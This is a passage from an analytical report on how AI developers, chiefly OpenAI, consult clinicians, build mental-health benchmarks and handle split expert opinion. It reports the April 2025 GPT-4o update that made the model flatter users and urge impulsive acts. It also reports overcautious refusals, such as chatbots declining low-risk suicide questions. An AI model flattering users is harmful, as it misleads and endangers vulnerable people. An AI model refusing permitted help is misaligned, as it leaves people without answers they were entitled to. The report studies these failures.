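These tasks give clinicians very different amounts of influence. A clinician who writes ideal replies provides examples the model may learn to imitate, while one who rates finished replies can only judge the options OpenAI supplies. OpenAI did not say how many people did each task, so the figure of 170 does not show how many experts shaped any one decision.

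Psychiatrists and psychologists compared models on 1,814 replies, of which 677 were about psychosis, mania and related problems, 630 about suicide and self-harm, and 507 about emotional reliance. That is fewer than 11 replies for each of the 170 clinicians if all of them took part and only one rated each reply. More than one clinician must have rated at least some replies, because OpenAI reported agreement between clinicians of 71% to 77%, but it did not say how many.

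In August 2026 OpenAI said it worked with more than 260 mental-health experts. That figure is hard to compare with the network's total of nearly 300, which also includes physicians from other fields.

#### Training, testing and monitoring

OpenAI uses the guides to teach the model which replies to give. It then tests the new version on conversations chosen because models tend to handle them badly. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated graders scored the October version of GPT-5 as following the guide 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the October version than from the older GPT-4o.

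OpenAI also estimates how often replies in real conversations fall short of the guide, and its claim of a 65% to 80% improvement comes from these estimates. Since October 2025, its standard safety tests for new models have included emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide. A clinician's judgement about one remark can therefore affect later versions of ChatGPT.

But OpenAI uses the same guide to define success at every stage. If encouraging this user to seek human company is a mistake, training will make the mistake more common, and the graders will score it as an improvement. Monitoring would also miss it unless OpenAI asked users what they did next or tracked how they fared.

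### Where disagreement can disappear

OpenAI acknowledges that its experts sometimes disagree and says measuring this disagreement helps it align the model with sound clinical judgement. It has not explained what it does when they disagree. Standard ways of turning ratings into training data can unintentionally hide disagreement.

Suppose five clinicians review the reply to the user who prefers AIs to people, and three approve of it. Only two approve of a shorter reply that just asks about the user's friends.

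| Stage | What remains of the 3–2 split |
|---|---|
| The clinicians' own ratings | Three approve and two object |
| A majority verdict | "Desirable", the same as if all five had approved |
| A scoring model trained on every vote | A 60% chance that a clinician would approve |
| A chatbot trained to earn high scores | It gives this reply most of the time |
| An automated grader that follows the majority | A pass |

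Keeping every vote in the training data does not necessarily solve the problem. The longer reply has a predicted approval of 60% and the shorter one 40%, so a chatbot trained to maximise predicted approval will favour the longer one. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, which may preserve some variety in its replies. But the training won't teach the chatbot to give the shorter reply to the users who would benefit from it unless the clinicians explain when it is better.

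When a 3–2 expert vote between two replies becomes a rule, people who later work on the product don't see how close the vote was or why two experts objected. If they did, they might test both replies or find out more about the user before choosing one. The majority may still be right, and giving 40% of users the other reply at random to match the vote would not be an improvement.

A company can also lose disagreement by choosing its experts or its questions too narrowly. If it recruits only clinicians who think a chatbot should offer emotional support, nobody will object to chatbots doing so. If it drops every test item that split the experts, they will largely agree on the remaining items, but the test will leave out the hardest cases.

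### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark with a fixed set of test conversations and scoring criteria that outsiders can examine and any developer can use (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped build it. According to OpenAI, most earlier tests focused on emergencies and scored replies against broad criteria chosen in advance, so less was known about more ordinary conversations.

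People also ask chatbots about difficult relationships, everyday stress or how to help someone they love. Far more users have these conversations than have emergencies, so a small improvement could help many people. But a good reply is often harder to define, because there may be no obvious danger to avoid and the right advice depends on what the user wants.

The benchmark has 1,215 conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a news brief written by an AI model. The synthetic conversations cover 19 languages and range from everyday problems to emergencies. The simulated users fall into four groups, including teenagers, adults and people caring for someone else. The experts came from 22 countries.

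These figures give an average of 4.3 criteria per conversation, compared with between 6 and 20 in DistressBench. A shorter list is easier for an expert to check, but each criterion has more effect on the score.

The 80 experts are also spread across 22 countries, fewer than four per country on average, so one clinician's opinion may be taken to represent a whole country's practice. Addressing Psychiatrist C's concern about culture would require several clinicians from each country, since clinicians from the same country can disagree as sharply as those from different countries.

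#### How weighted criteria produce a score

Weights let experts record that some parts of a reply matter more than others. Take a message from a 15-year-old who has been cutting herself, and suppose the experts give three criteria these weights:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks whether she is safe now | 8 |
| Suggests an adult she trusts | 5 |
| Uses language suited to her age | 2 |

A reply that only asks about her safety earns 8 of the 15 points (53%), while one that does everything else earns 7 (47%). If the experts had given the safety question a weight of 6 instead of 8, the second reply would score higher, by 54% to 46%. Two clinicians could therefore agree on what each reply contains but disagree about which is better because they weight the safety question differently.

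It is therefore important to know how the experts settled the criteria and weights. OpenAI's earlier medical benchmark, HealthBench (2025), shows one approach. Doctors wrote criteria for individual conversations, and a stricter set of criteria applied to a conversation only if several doctors agreed they belonged there. Requiring agreement protects the score from one doctor's unusual opinion, but it also excludes the issues on which doctors are most divided. Readers cannot tell from MentalHealthBench's total of 5,262 criteria how many experts supported each one.

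Users might also choose different weights from clinicians. The teenager in the example may care most about whether ChatGPT will tell her mother, which none of the three criteria covers. OpenAI's announcement includes users' perspectives on mental health as a topic separate from the experts' work. Users' opinions influence a score only if they change the conversations, the criteria or the weights.

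#### What outsiders can do with an open benchmark

Publishing a benchmark is useful mainly because people with no connection to the company can challenge it. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) challenged the mental-health part of OpenAI's HealthBench. Clinicians on the research team reviewed the material and released their ratings without individual names, and the study had no external funding. Because OpenAI had chosen the original conversations, the team could criticise its selection but could not see what it had left out.

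They warn that a score measures how well a model's replies follow a rubric in fixed conversations, and should not count as evidence that the model is safe or effective. In a fixed conversation, the user's earlier messages never change. A chatbot can score well for suggesting a doctor without handling the user's next message, which might say that she cannot afford one.

The same caution applies to MentalHealthBench. OpenAI helps define good behaviour and sells one of the models that developers will compare on the test. Its models may do well partly because it trained them to follow similar principles. A company that agrees with those principles could still consider the result fair, but a clinician who disagrees with them has little reason to choose the highest-scoring model.

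### ImpactBench and the choice of weights

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several other universities have taken a more open approach to choosing the criteria. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, lets outside experts submit behaviours for the test if they justify each one with published research or other evidence. The current version has 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. They cover learning, relationships, privacy, physical health and many other areas, so ImpactBench is much broader than MentalHealthBench.

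Each measure is something a chatbot might do, labelled as good or bad for the user. Simulated users talk with the chatbot, and an automated grader then checks for the behaviour. The team ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, or six per measure for each model. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%.

The models commonly did well at emotional support but poorly at supporting users' own learning. For example, a chatbot can skilfully comfort a student who is worried about an essay, then write it for her. A test limited to mental health would assess only how well it comforted her.

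Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed with the weights, the choice of benchmark and the user's age, so a company could rise or fall in the ranking without changing its model. The public website lets readers trace an overall score back to individual measures and transcripts, so they can at least see which choices produced it.

Human experts also checked some of the automated grader's verdicts, and the majority agreed with it 83.3% of the time. The kappa was 0.667, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 50%. This is a reasonable result for the grader, but it does not show how often the experts disagreed with one another, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same majority verdict.

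### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

Other AI companies also consult experts, but each has published different details about how it does so. A company that describes more advisers may just be publicising them more, so these accounts are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

Besides sharing anonymised data with Transluce, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it was working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The association was to bring together clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm to advise on Claude's replies. This arrangement addresses the gap critics saw in OpenAI's council, but Anthropic still decides how to use the advice.

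Google relies partly on its own staff for expert advice. Megan Jones Bell, a psychologist, was its clinical director for consumer and mental health in 2025. That year Google helped produce a guide for mental-health organisations that wanted to use AI. The guide shows that Google has relevant expertise, but it does not describe how clinicians shape Gemini. Google DeepMind's agreement with Transluce gave outsiders a way to examine Gemini.

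The clearest view of Meta's process came from a leaked internal guide, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. The guide ran to more than 200 pages and, like OpenAI's taxonomies, set out which chatbot replies the company considered acceptable. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with Meta's chief ethicist, even though it allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Few child psychologists would have accepted that rule, but outsiders could not object to it until the guide leaked. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them.

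Character.AI said in 2024 that it had worked with online-safety specialists, including the non-profit ConnectSafely, on features for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It also promised to set up and fund an independent non-profit laboratory for research on AI safety. The ban was a much larger change than new wording or an extra warning, but the company made it while facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts influenced the decision.

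## What happens when advisers and the company want different things?

It is easy for a company to consult experts who recommend what it already wants to do. Two episodes at OpenAI are more revealing, because people whose job was to advise the company had doubts about something it was keen to release. The first is ChatGPT's adult mode. Most of what is known about events inside the company comes from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which relied partly on unnamed sources. The second is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself has described in detail.

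### ChatGPT's adult mode

In a May 2024 document, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide" sexual content in suitable settings. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said users should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, according to Michigan Public (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded warier in August 2025. When an interviewer asked him to name a decision that had been best for the world but had held OpenAI back, he said the company had not yet put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reports.

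On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI presented its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health, but that this made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no such problems. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he kept to that position when critics objected. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, ruled out the same feature a week later, according to another Fortune article (2025).

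The council had first met in person the week before the announcement, but OpenAI's description of the meeting does not mention erotica. OpenAI briefed the members on the plan in January 2026, and they unanimously objected, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that AI-generated erotica would encourage emotional reliance and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members it would go ahead despite their concerns, so their advice could still affect how it launched the feature but probably not whether it did.

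The worry about reliance was plausible but untested, since neither of the large trials of attachment to chatbots studied sexual conversations. At least some figures supported the worry about minors. OpenAI's age-estimation software had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be 12 million people.

Most of those 12 million would not have looked for erotica, and some reports suggest that users would have faced a further check. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* describes planned age verification in the app's code, while other reports say OpenAI intended to rely on its age estimates. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly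 won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Both statements may be true, but they don't answer the council's objection, because an error rate that is acceptable for choosing a teenager's default settings may be far too high for keeping explicit material away from children.

Former staff had their own reasons for doubt. Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when a customer used the company's AI to run a text-based role-playing game. In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he recalls that the stories turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions, and that the AI sometimes started them. OpenAI reportedly had a similar problem with adult mode five years later.

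### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March 2026, saying that other work was a higher priority for more users. On 26 March it confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely. The reasons in the table come from the company's statements and from press reports summarised by The Decoder, Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

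| Possible reason | Detail | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| The council's warning | Unanimous in January, but OpenAI kept working towards a launch | Wall Street Journal |
| Staff objections | Some doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and one senior employee left over it | Financial Times, which quoted the employee without a name |
| Investors' objections | Some saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside" | Two unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
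| The age check | It made errors more than 10% of the time | Press reports; OpenAI called the rate normal for the industry |
| Training problems | Models that learned from sexual material also described illegal acts | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| Lack of evidence | OpenAI wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment | OpenAI |
| Other priorities | OpenAI wanted to concentrate on tools such as coding assistants | OpenAI |

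The council's objection was not enough to stop the plan. Work continued for about two months after the January briefing, and in March OpenAI still told the Journal that it believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Futurism. By then investors had also seen a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which alarmed them, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. The Next Web suggests investors' objection may have been decisive. That is a reasonable guess, because OpenAI needs their money, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

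The advisers may still have contributed. OpenAI said it wanted research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment, which would address the danger the advisers had described. The company may have come round to their view, or it may have found their reason easier to give in public than the investors'. The council's warning, which OpenAI had been able to set aside in January, also became a public embarrassment when the Journal reported it in March, shortly before the company shelved the plan.

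Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had set no launch date for the adult-content option but had not cancelled the idea. The company had still not launched it by early December.

### The update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

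OpenAI already used training signals such as accuracy and safety, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding users' ratings to the main signal can change which of two replies scores higher. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.69 and the frank one 0.68, so training makes flattery more common.

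OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Check | What it covered or found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results were generally good, but no test for launches tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with questions on topics such as suicide and health |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
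| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The staff experts were experienced model designers rather than clinicians. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but pre-launch checks did not yet include their work.

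OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable data and a vague unease. It chose the data, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". The trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery even when it is bad for them. Running the same trial with more users would have made OpenAI more confident without correcting the mistake.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and much shorter explanation.

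OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user data look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. The programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025).

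These promises would have given the testers' unease far more weight in April. But OpenAI still decides which concerns are serious enough to block a launch. If the company published how often it had used the rule, it would be easier to tell whether the rule works.

The update was only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails in March 2025, a month before the update, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the earlier version could not have solved the problem, because that version had it too.

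Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records such cases. The allegations concern the model's original release in May 2024, so they neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's account of the April update. If the cases go far enough that OpenAI has to hand over documents, outsiders may learn who gave the warnings and who read them.

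### What gives advice influence

Advisers have the most influence when a company consults them before it has committed itself. By January, OpenAI had announced adult mode and missed its first launch date, so agreeing with the council would have meant backing down publicly. If it had asked in September, it could have followed the same advice by dropping an idea. The April testers saw the model before its public release, but by then acting on their unease would have meant holding back a finished product.

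Early advice can still have no effect if nobody is required to respond to it. After their trial with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's safety researchers thought of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

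The colleagues were right that the trial could not show that long sessions caused harm. But their doubts were a reason to test break reminders, and OpenAI could have begun a test that spring. If the product team had been required to answer the researchers in writing within a month, it would have had to accept the idea, reject it or say what evidence would change its mind.

Publishing advice puts pressure on a company without taking the decision away from it. The FDA's advisory committees, for example, vote in public, but the agency can overrule them. In 2020 one committee rejected the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 and three committee members resigned, but doctors could weigh the disagreement before prescribing it. OpenAI's users learned of the council's objection only because somebody told a newspaper. However, a company may share less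 with advisers who can reveal its plans.

The power to delay a launch helps most when a problem is easy to find once someone looks for it. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within days of the launch, so a week's delay and a test for sycophancy might have caught it. A delay would have helped less with adult mode, because nobody could have learned in a week how erotic conversations affect people over a year.

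Advisers whose income depends on the company may hesitate to use any of these powers. OpenAI reportedly fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026, after she had criticised adult mode. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Journal report covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Colleagues might still conclude that she was fired for her criticism and keep quiet, though the order of events does not show that she was.

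A dispute in October 2026 raised the same concern outside mental health. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the freedom to disagree openly and consult outside experts is a safety mechanism, and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing the researchers for speaking out and says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned around the same time and called for AI companies to operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

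Independence alone does not make a company listen. The council's members had ties to OpenAI but still unanimously opposed adult mode in private, and OpenAI continued with it anyway. The investors had a direct financial interest in OpenAI and may have had more effect than anyone, because they could withhold something it needed. Advisers who can resign publicly or publish their objections have a little of that power.

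### Why the company should still make the decision

This doesn't mean that advisers should have a veto. If a council could block a feature, it would in effect approve the ones it let through, and a company facing a lawsuit could point to that approval. Users and courts can hold a company responsible more easily than eight part-time experts. By saying that it remains responsible for its decisions, OpenAI is partly refusing to give up control, but it is also making clear who must answer for them.

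Advisers' expertise also covers only part of what is at stake. OpenAI chose its council for expertise in well-being and young people, so its members were well placed to notice harm to a lonely user or a 14-year-old. They had no special authority to decide how much freedom adults should have to read legal erotica, or how much privacy adults should give up to prove their age. Experts may also lean towards caution because people blame them for harm they allow but rarely for benefits they prevent.

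The company's view is biased too. The Journal reports that Altman suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue, so OpenAI had a financial reason to judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI could reduce that bias by having someone with no stake in the launch write down the benefits, the harms and the advisers' objections before executives decide.

The April testers' unease proved justified, but no one could have known that at the time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year and has not said how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out to be fine. If testers objected to 10 updates out of 50 and two of those 10 proved harmful, cancelling all 10 would lose eight good updates. Delaying each of the 10 by a week to investigate would be a much smaller loss. OpenAI could find out how reliable its testers' unease is by recording every objection and checking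 later which ones were right.

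## How should a developer decide when experts are split and evidence is thin?

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot that they have thoughts of suicide but no plan to act. A cautious design gives the person a crisis line and encourages them to call. Another design gives the same crisis line, then helps the person write a safety plan. Experts could reasonably disagree about which is better, because the evidence for safety plans comes from patients who wrote them with a clinician.

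### Work out what the experts disagree about

| Source of disagreement | Example | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether people who write a plan with a chatbot attempt suicide less often | A trial |
| Values | How much risk of a death linked to the chatbot is acceptable in return for helping many other users | Discussion, then a decision that someone answers for |
| Missing context | One expert pictures a user who lives alone, another a user who sees a psychiatrist every week | A question to the user |

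A developer can sort most disagreements by asking each expert what would change their mind. An expert who says "a trial showing fewer suicide attempts" disagrees about facts. One who asks whether the user lives alone needs to know more about the user's circumstances. If an expert thinks a company should never do this work, whatever a trial finds, the disagreement is about values. Some experts will give more than one of these answers, and the developer then has to address each one.

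Missing context is a common cause of disagreement among experts. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read patients' notes and decided whether they knew enough to make a diagnosis. Most of their disagreements were about whether a note contained enough information, and a third psychiatrist settled them. A chatbot can ask the user for missing information, but the answer helps only if the chatbot uses it well. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users, across several ways of disclosing their circumstances.

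Consulting more clinicians will not settle a disagreement about values, but a developer could give the people most affected by the decision a say in it. *Developing Language and Image Use Guidance for Communicating About Suicide* describes an Australian project that gave people with experience of suicide, mental illness or addiction equal standing with professionals. A developer could do the same when deciding about safety plans, though this would not prove the decision right.

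### Panels that record disagreement

RAND developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to find out whether experts agree. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually until their opinions converge or stop changing. Anonymity prevents a forceful or senior member from dominating. A weakness, according to *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, is that researchers have no agreed definition of consensus, so the organisers should decide what level of agreement counts as consensus before they start.

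Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues, in *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*, used two Delphi rounds to decide which dangers a chatbot should watch for and the least it should do about each. They invited 336 experts, of whom 52 took part and 39 finished. The panel decided that a chatbot should at least provide crisis contacts to users with suicidal thoughts, suggest a professional to those with depression, offer self-help exercises to those with anxiety, and listen with empathy to those who are isolated.

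These choices don't match the trial results, which show more benefit from chatbots for depression than for anxiety. The panel may have been judging how dangerous each problem is rather than how well a chatbot can help with it. The main results also include only the most popular response for each danger, and with six to choose from, that response could have had well under half the votes.

About 95% of the experts who finished were in Italy, and 64% had five years' experience or less. Bolpagni and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians protective of their profession may have favoured referral. Their paper is inconsistent about psychosis. According to the text, the panel dropped psychotic symptoms because a chatbot can't detect them reliably, but those symptoms rank third in priority in the final table.

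The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which dates from the 1980s, is better suited to a split panel because it does not aim for consensus. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out the steps:

1. Staff review the research and write a list of specific situations.
2. Experts, often nine of them, rate each situation alone, from 1 (the harms of acting greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse).
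3. The experts meet for a day or two. Each sees their own ratings beside the group's, and a moderator leads a discussion of the differences.
4. Each expert rates every situation again.
5. Staff classify the action as appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls between.

Staff also classify an action as uncertain, whatever the median, if the panel disagrees. On a panel of nine, that means at least three experts rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. These invented ratings show how the method might work for a chatbot that offers to write a safety plan:

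| Situation | Nine ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has suicidal thoughts | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 5 | Uncertain |
| The user has suicidal thoughts and intends to act tonight | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Inappropriate |
| The user has suicidal thoughts but no plan | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain |

In this example, the experts learn through discussion that some of them were picturing a user about to act, who needs emergency help before anything else. The panel therefore splits the original situation in two, as Fitch and colleagues recommend when experts turn out to be thinking of different patients. The split resolves the disagreement about users in immediate danger but not about those without a plan. For users without a plan, the average rating of 5.8 would suggest mild approval, even though three experts think the feature does more harm than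 good.

Fitch and colleagues say uncertain ratings can show where a trial would be most useful. They also warn that panels are less reliable when the research is weak. Separate panels agreed less about hysterectomy, for example, than about heart procedures with better evidence. Since the research on chatbots is weaker still, a company would be wise to ask two panels about an important question.

### Keep the full range of answers

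*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) preserves disagreement in MENTAT, a set of 203 questions about everyday psychiatric work. Most have one correct answer, but 57 questions on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) and documentation are deliberately ambiguous.

Eight clinicians rated the five possible answers to each ambiguous question from 0 to 100, judging each answer separately. The researchers turned the ratings into head-to-head comparisons, so an answer rated 80 beat one rated 60 whether the clinician was strict or lenient. They then used a statistical model to give each answer a score, β, that best explained the comparisons. In its basic form, the model is:

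chance that a clinician prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β of B − β of A))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, the model predicts that a clinician will prefer A about 73% of the time. The researchers' version also adjusts for clinicians' rating habits. They converted the scores into each answer's share of preference, which Stanford AI Lab calls a soft label. They kept questions on which clinicians agreed little because they wanted to study that ambiguity.

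One of the experts then identified answers that were objectively wrong, and the researchers set those answers' shares to zero. If five answers had shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the 5% answer was wrong, the others would rise to about 42%, 32%, 16% and 11%. This method allows several acceptable answers while ruling out bad ones. But a developer should have several experts decide what to rule out, because one person's mistake could remove a reasonable answer.

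Lamparth and colleagues collected 657 sets of ratings, an average of 11.5 per question. That average is higher than the number of clinicians, so some must have rated the same question more than once, and it overstates how many independent opinions each label contains. The clinicians all practised in the United States. The researchers chose not to mix countries because laws on matters such as involuntary treatment differ. A company with users worldwide would need separate labels for each legal system.

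A developer can use the spread of expert preferences to decide what to do next, though a 42% share of preference doesn't mean a reply has a 42% chance of being right. If one reply has nearly all the support, the developer can make it the rule. If two replies have strong support, the developer can look for a question to ask the user that would decide between them, or test both.

### When a split justifies an experiment

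Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that a randomised trial can be ethical even if the doctor running it prefers one treatment, as long as the expert community honestly disagrees about which is better. He called this state clinical equipoise. His argument addresses the concern that trials are unfair to patients, because a doctor who thinks treatment B is better appears to owe it to every patient, but a trial gives some of them treatment A.

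The older standard required a doctor to see the evidence for treatments A and B as exactly balanced. Freedman pointed out that a hunch or the first few results could upset that balance, so almost no trial could meet the standard for long. He also argued that good medicine depends on evidence that convinces the profession rather than on one doctor's hunch. If competent doctors are split, it is largely luck whether a patient sees one who prefers A or one who prefers B.

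Critics reply that clinical equipoise is too permissive. A doctor with good reasons for preferring B may be right even if half her colleagues disagree, and her patient came for her best judgement. Freedman answered that the doctor should tell the patient that experts disagree, and disclose her own view if it is firm. The patient can then refuse to take part.

Freedman also required that the trial be able to settle the dispute. This rules out experiments on disagreements about values, since no result would resolve them. It also rules out trials that are too small or measure the wrong outcome. For the safety plan, a trial could be ethical if a panel remained split about users without a plan and the results were likely to change the experts' minds.

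A panel's ratings are better evidence of a split than an executive's impression that "experts disagree". How the panel splits also matters, because one dissenter among nine is very different from a five–four division. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, note that expert opinion can divide in many ways. They say equipoise should protect participants from care that everyone considers substandard and ensure that a trial produces useful knowledge.

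A trial should stop once no open-minded expert who knew the results would still prefer the losing option. Researchers sometimes keep testing past that point. For example, they ran 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, although the estimate of its effect had settled after 12.

### Five decision rules

A developer has to do something while the evidence is incomplete. Five common rules give different answers about the safety plan:

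| Rule | What it implies for users without a plan to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Give only the crisis line until research shows that the safety plan is safe | It overlooks people the plan would have helped |
| Expected benefit | Offer the plan if it will probably do more good than harm | The probabilities may be guesses |
| Fixed minimum | Always give the crisis line, and leave the plan to the developer's judgement | Experts may agree on very little |
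| User choice | Ask whether the person wants to write a plan | Users can't know which option works better |
| Staged release | Offer the plan to a few people, then expand or stop | Early results may measure the wrong thing |

#### Precaution and the harm of withholding help

Precaution makes most sense when a harm is irreversible and the user has a safer option. But a user who is given only a phone number may not call it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that many people in acute distress keep turning to general-purpose chatbots, although researchers have mostly recommended against using AI as a crisis resource. So a developer can't assume that a user turned away by its tool will reach a clinician.

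Refusing to engage can also do direct harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites emerging evidence that abrupt refusals cause distress. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 RAND comparison in which Gemini was less likely than ChatGPT or Claude to answer questions about suicide directly, even low-risk ones. This caution can leave a student or a worried parent without an answer and fail to help someone in danger.

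In medicine, the harm of withholding help is called underuse. The RAND/UCLA method includes an optional round in which experts say whether it would be improper not to offer a treatment. Fitch and colleagues cite a British study in which doctors gave heart procedures to many people who did not need them and failed to give them to many who did. A developer could likewise ask its panel to rate the harm of leaving a feature out.

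Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. That view is reasonable, but developers who hold it should say how much benefit they would give up to avoid causing harm.

#### Expected benefit

Suppose a developer believes there is a 60% chance that safety plans cut the share of these users who attempt suicide from 2% to 1.5%, and a 40% chance that they raise it to 2.5% because some people write a plan instead of calling for help. For every 100,000 users, the plans would either prevent 500 attempts or cause 500 more. The average result is 100 fewer attempts (0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500), so a developer following this rule would offer them.

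The developer could do better by finding out which belief is true. If a trial gave a reliable answer and the company offered the plan only if it worked, there would be, on average, 300 fewer attempts among the next 100,000 users (0.6 × 500). Testing first makes the most sense when both outcomes are plausible and a trial can distinguish between them reasonably quickly.

#### A fixed minimum

Experts who disagree about the best reply can still agree on a fixed minimum that a chatbot must always include. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) gives an example for adolescents. When a teenager reveals that they may be about to attempt suicide, the chatbot's next message should point them to emergency services or a crisis line. It should then keep urging them to get help until the danger has passed.

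Bentley and colleagues note that there are no universal guidelines yet on what chatbots must do about suicide risk. The Society for Digital Mental Health (2026) has brought together clinicians, patient organisations and developers to identify where they agree. A minimum standard that everyone must approve may be very weak, since one person could block any item. The RAND/UCLA definition of disagreement is a more workable test.

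A minimum standard that experts agree on doesn't settle the parts they dispute. Nearly all experts might agree that a tool should give users a crisis line number, but the developer still has to decide whether to add a safety plan.

#### User choice
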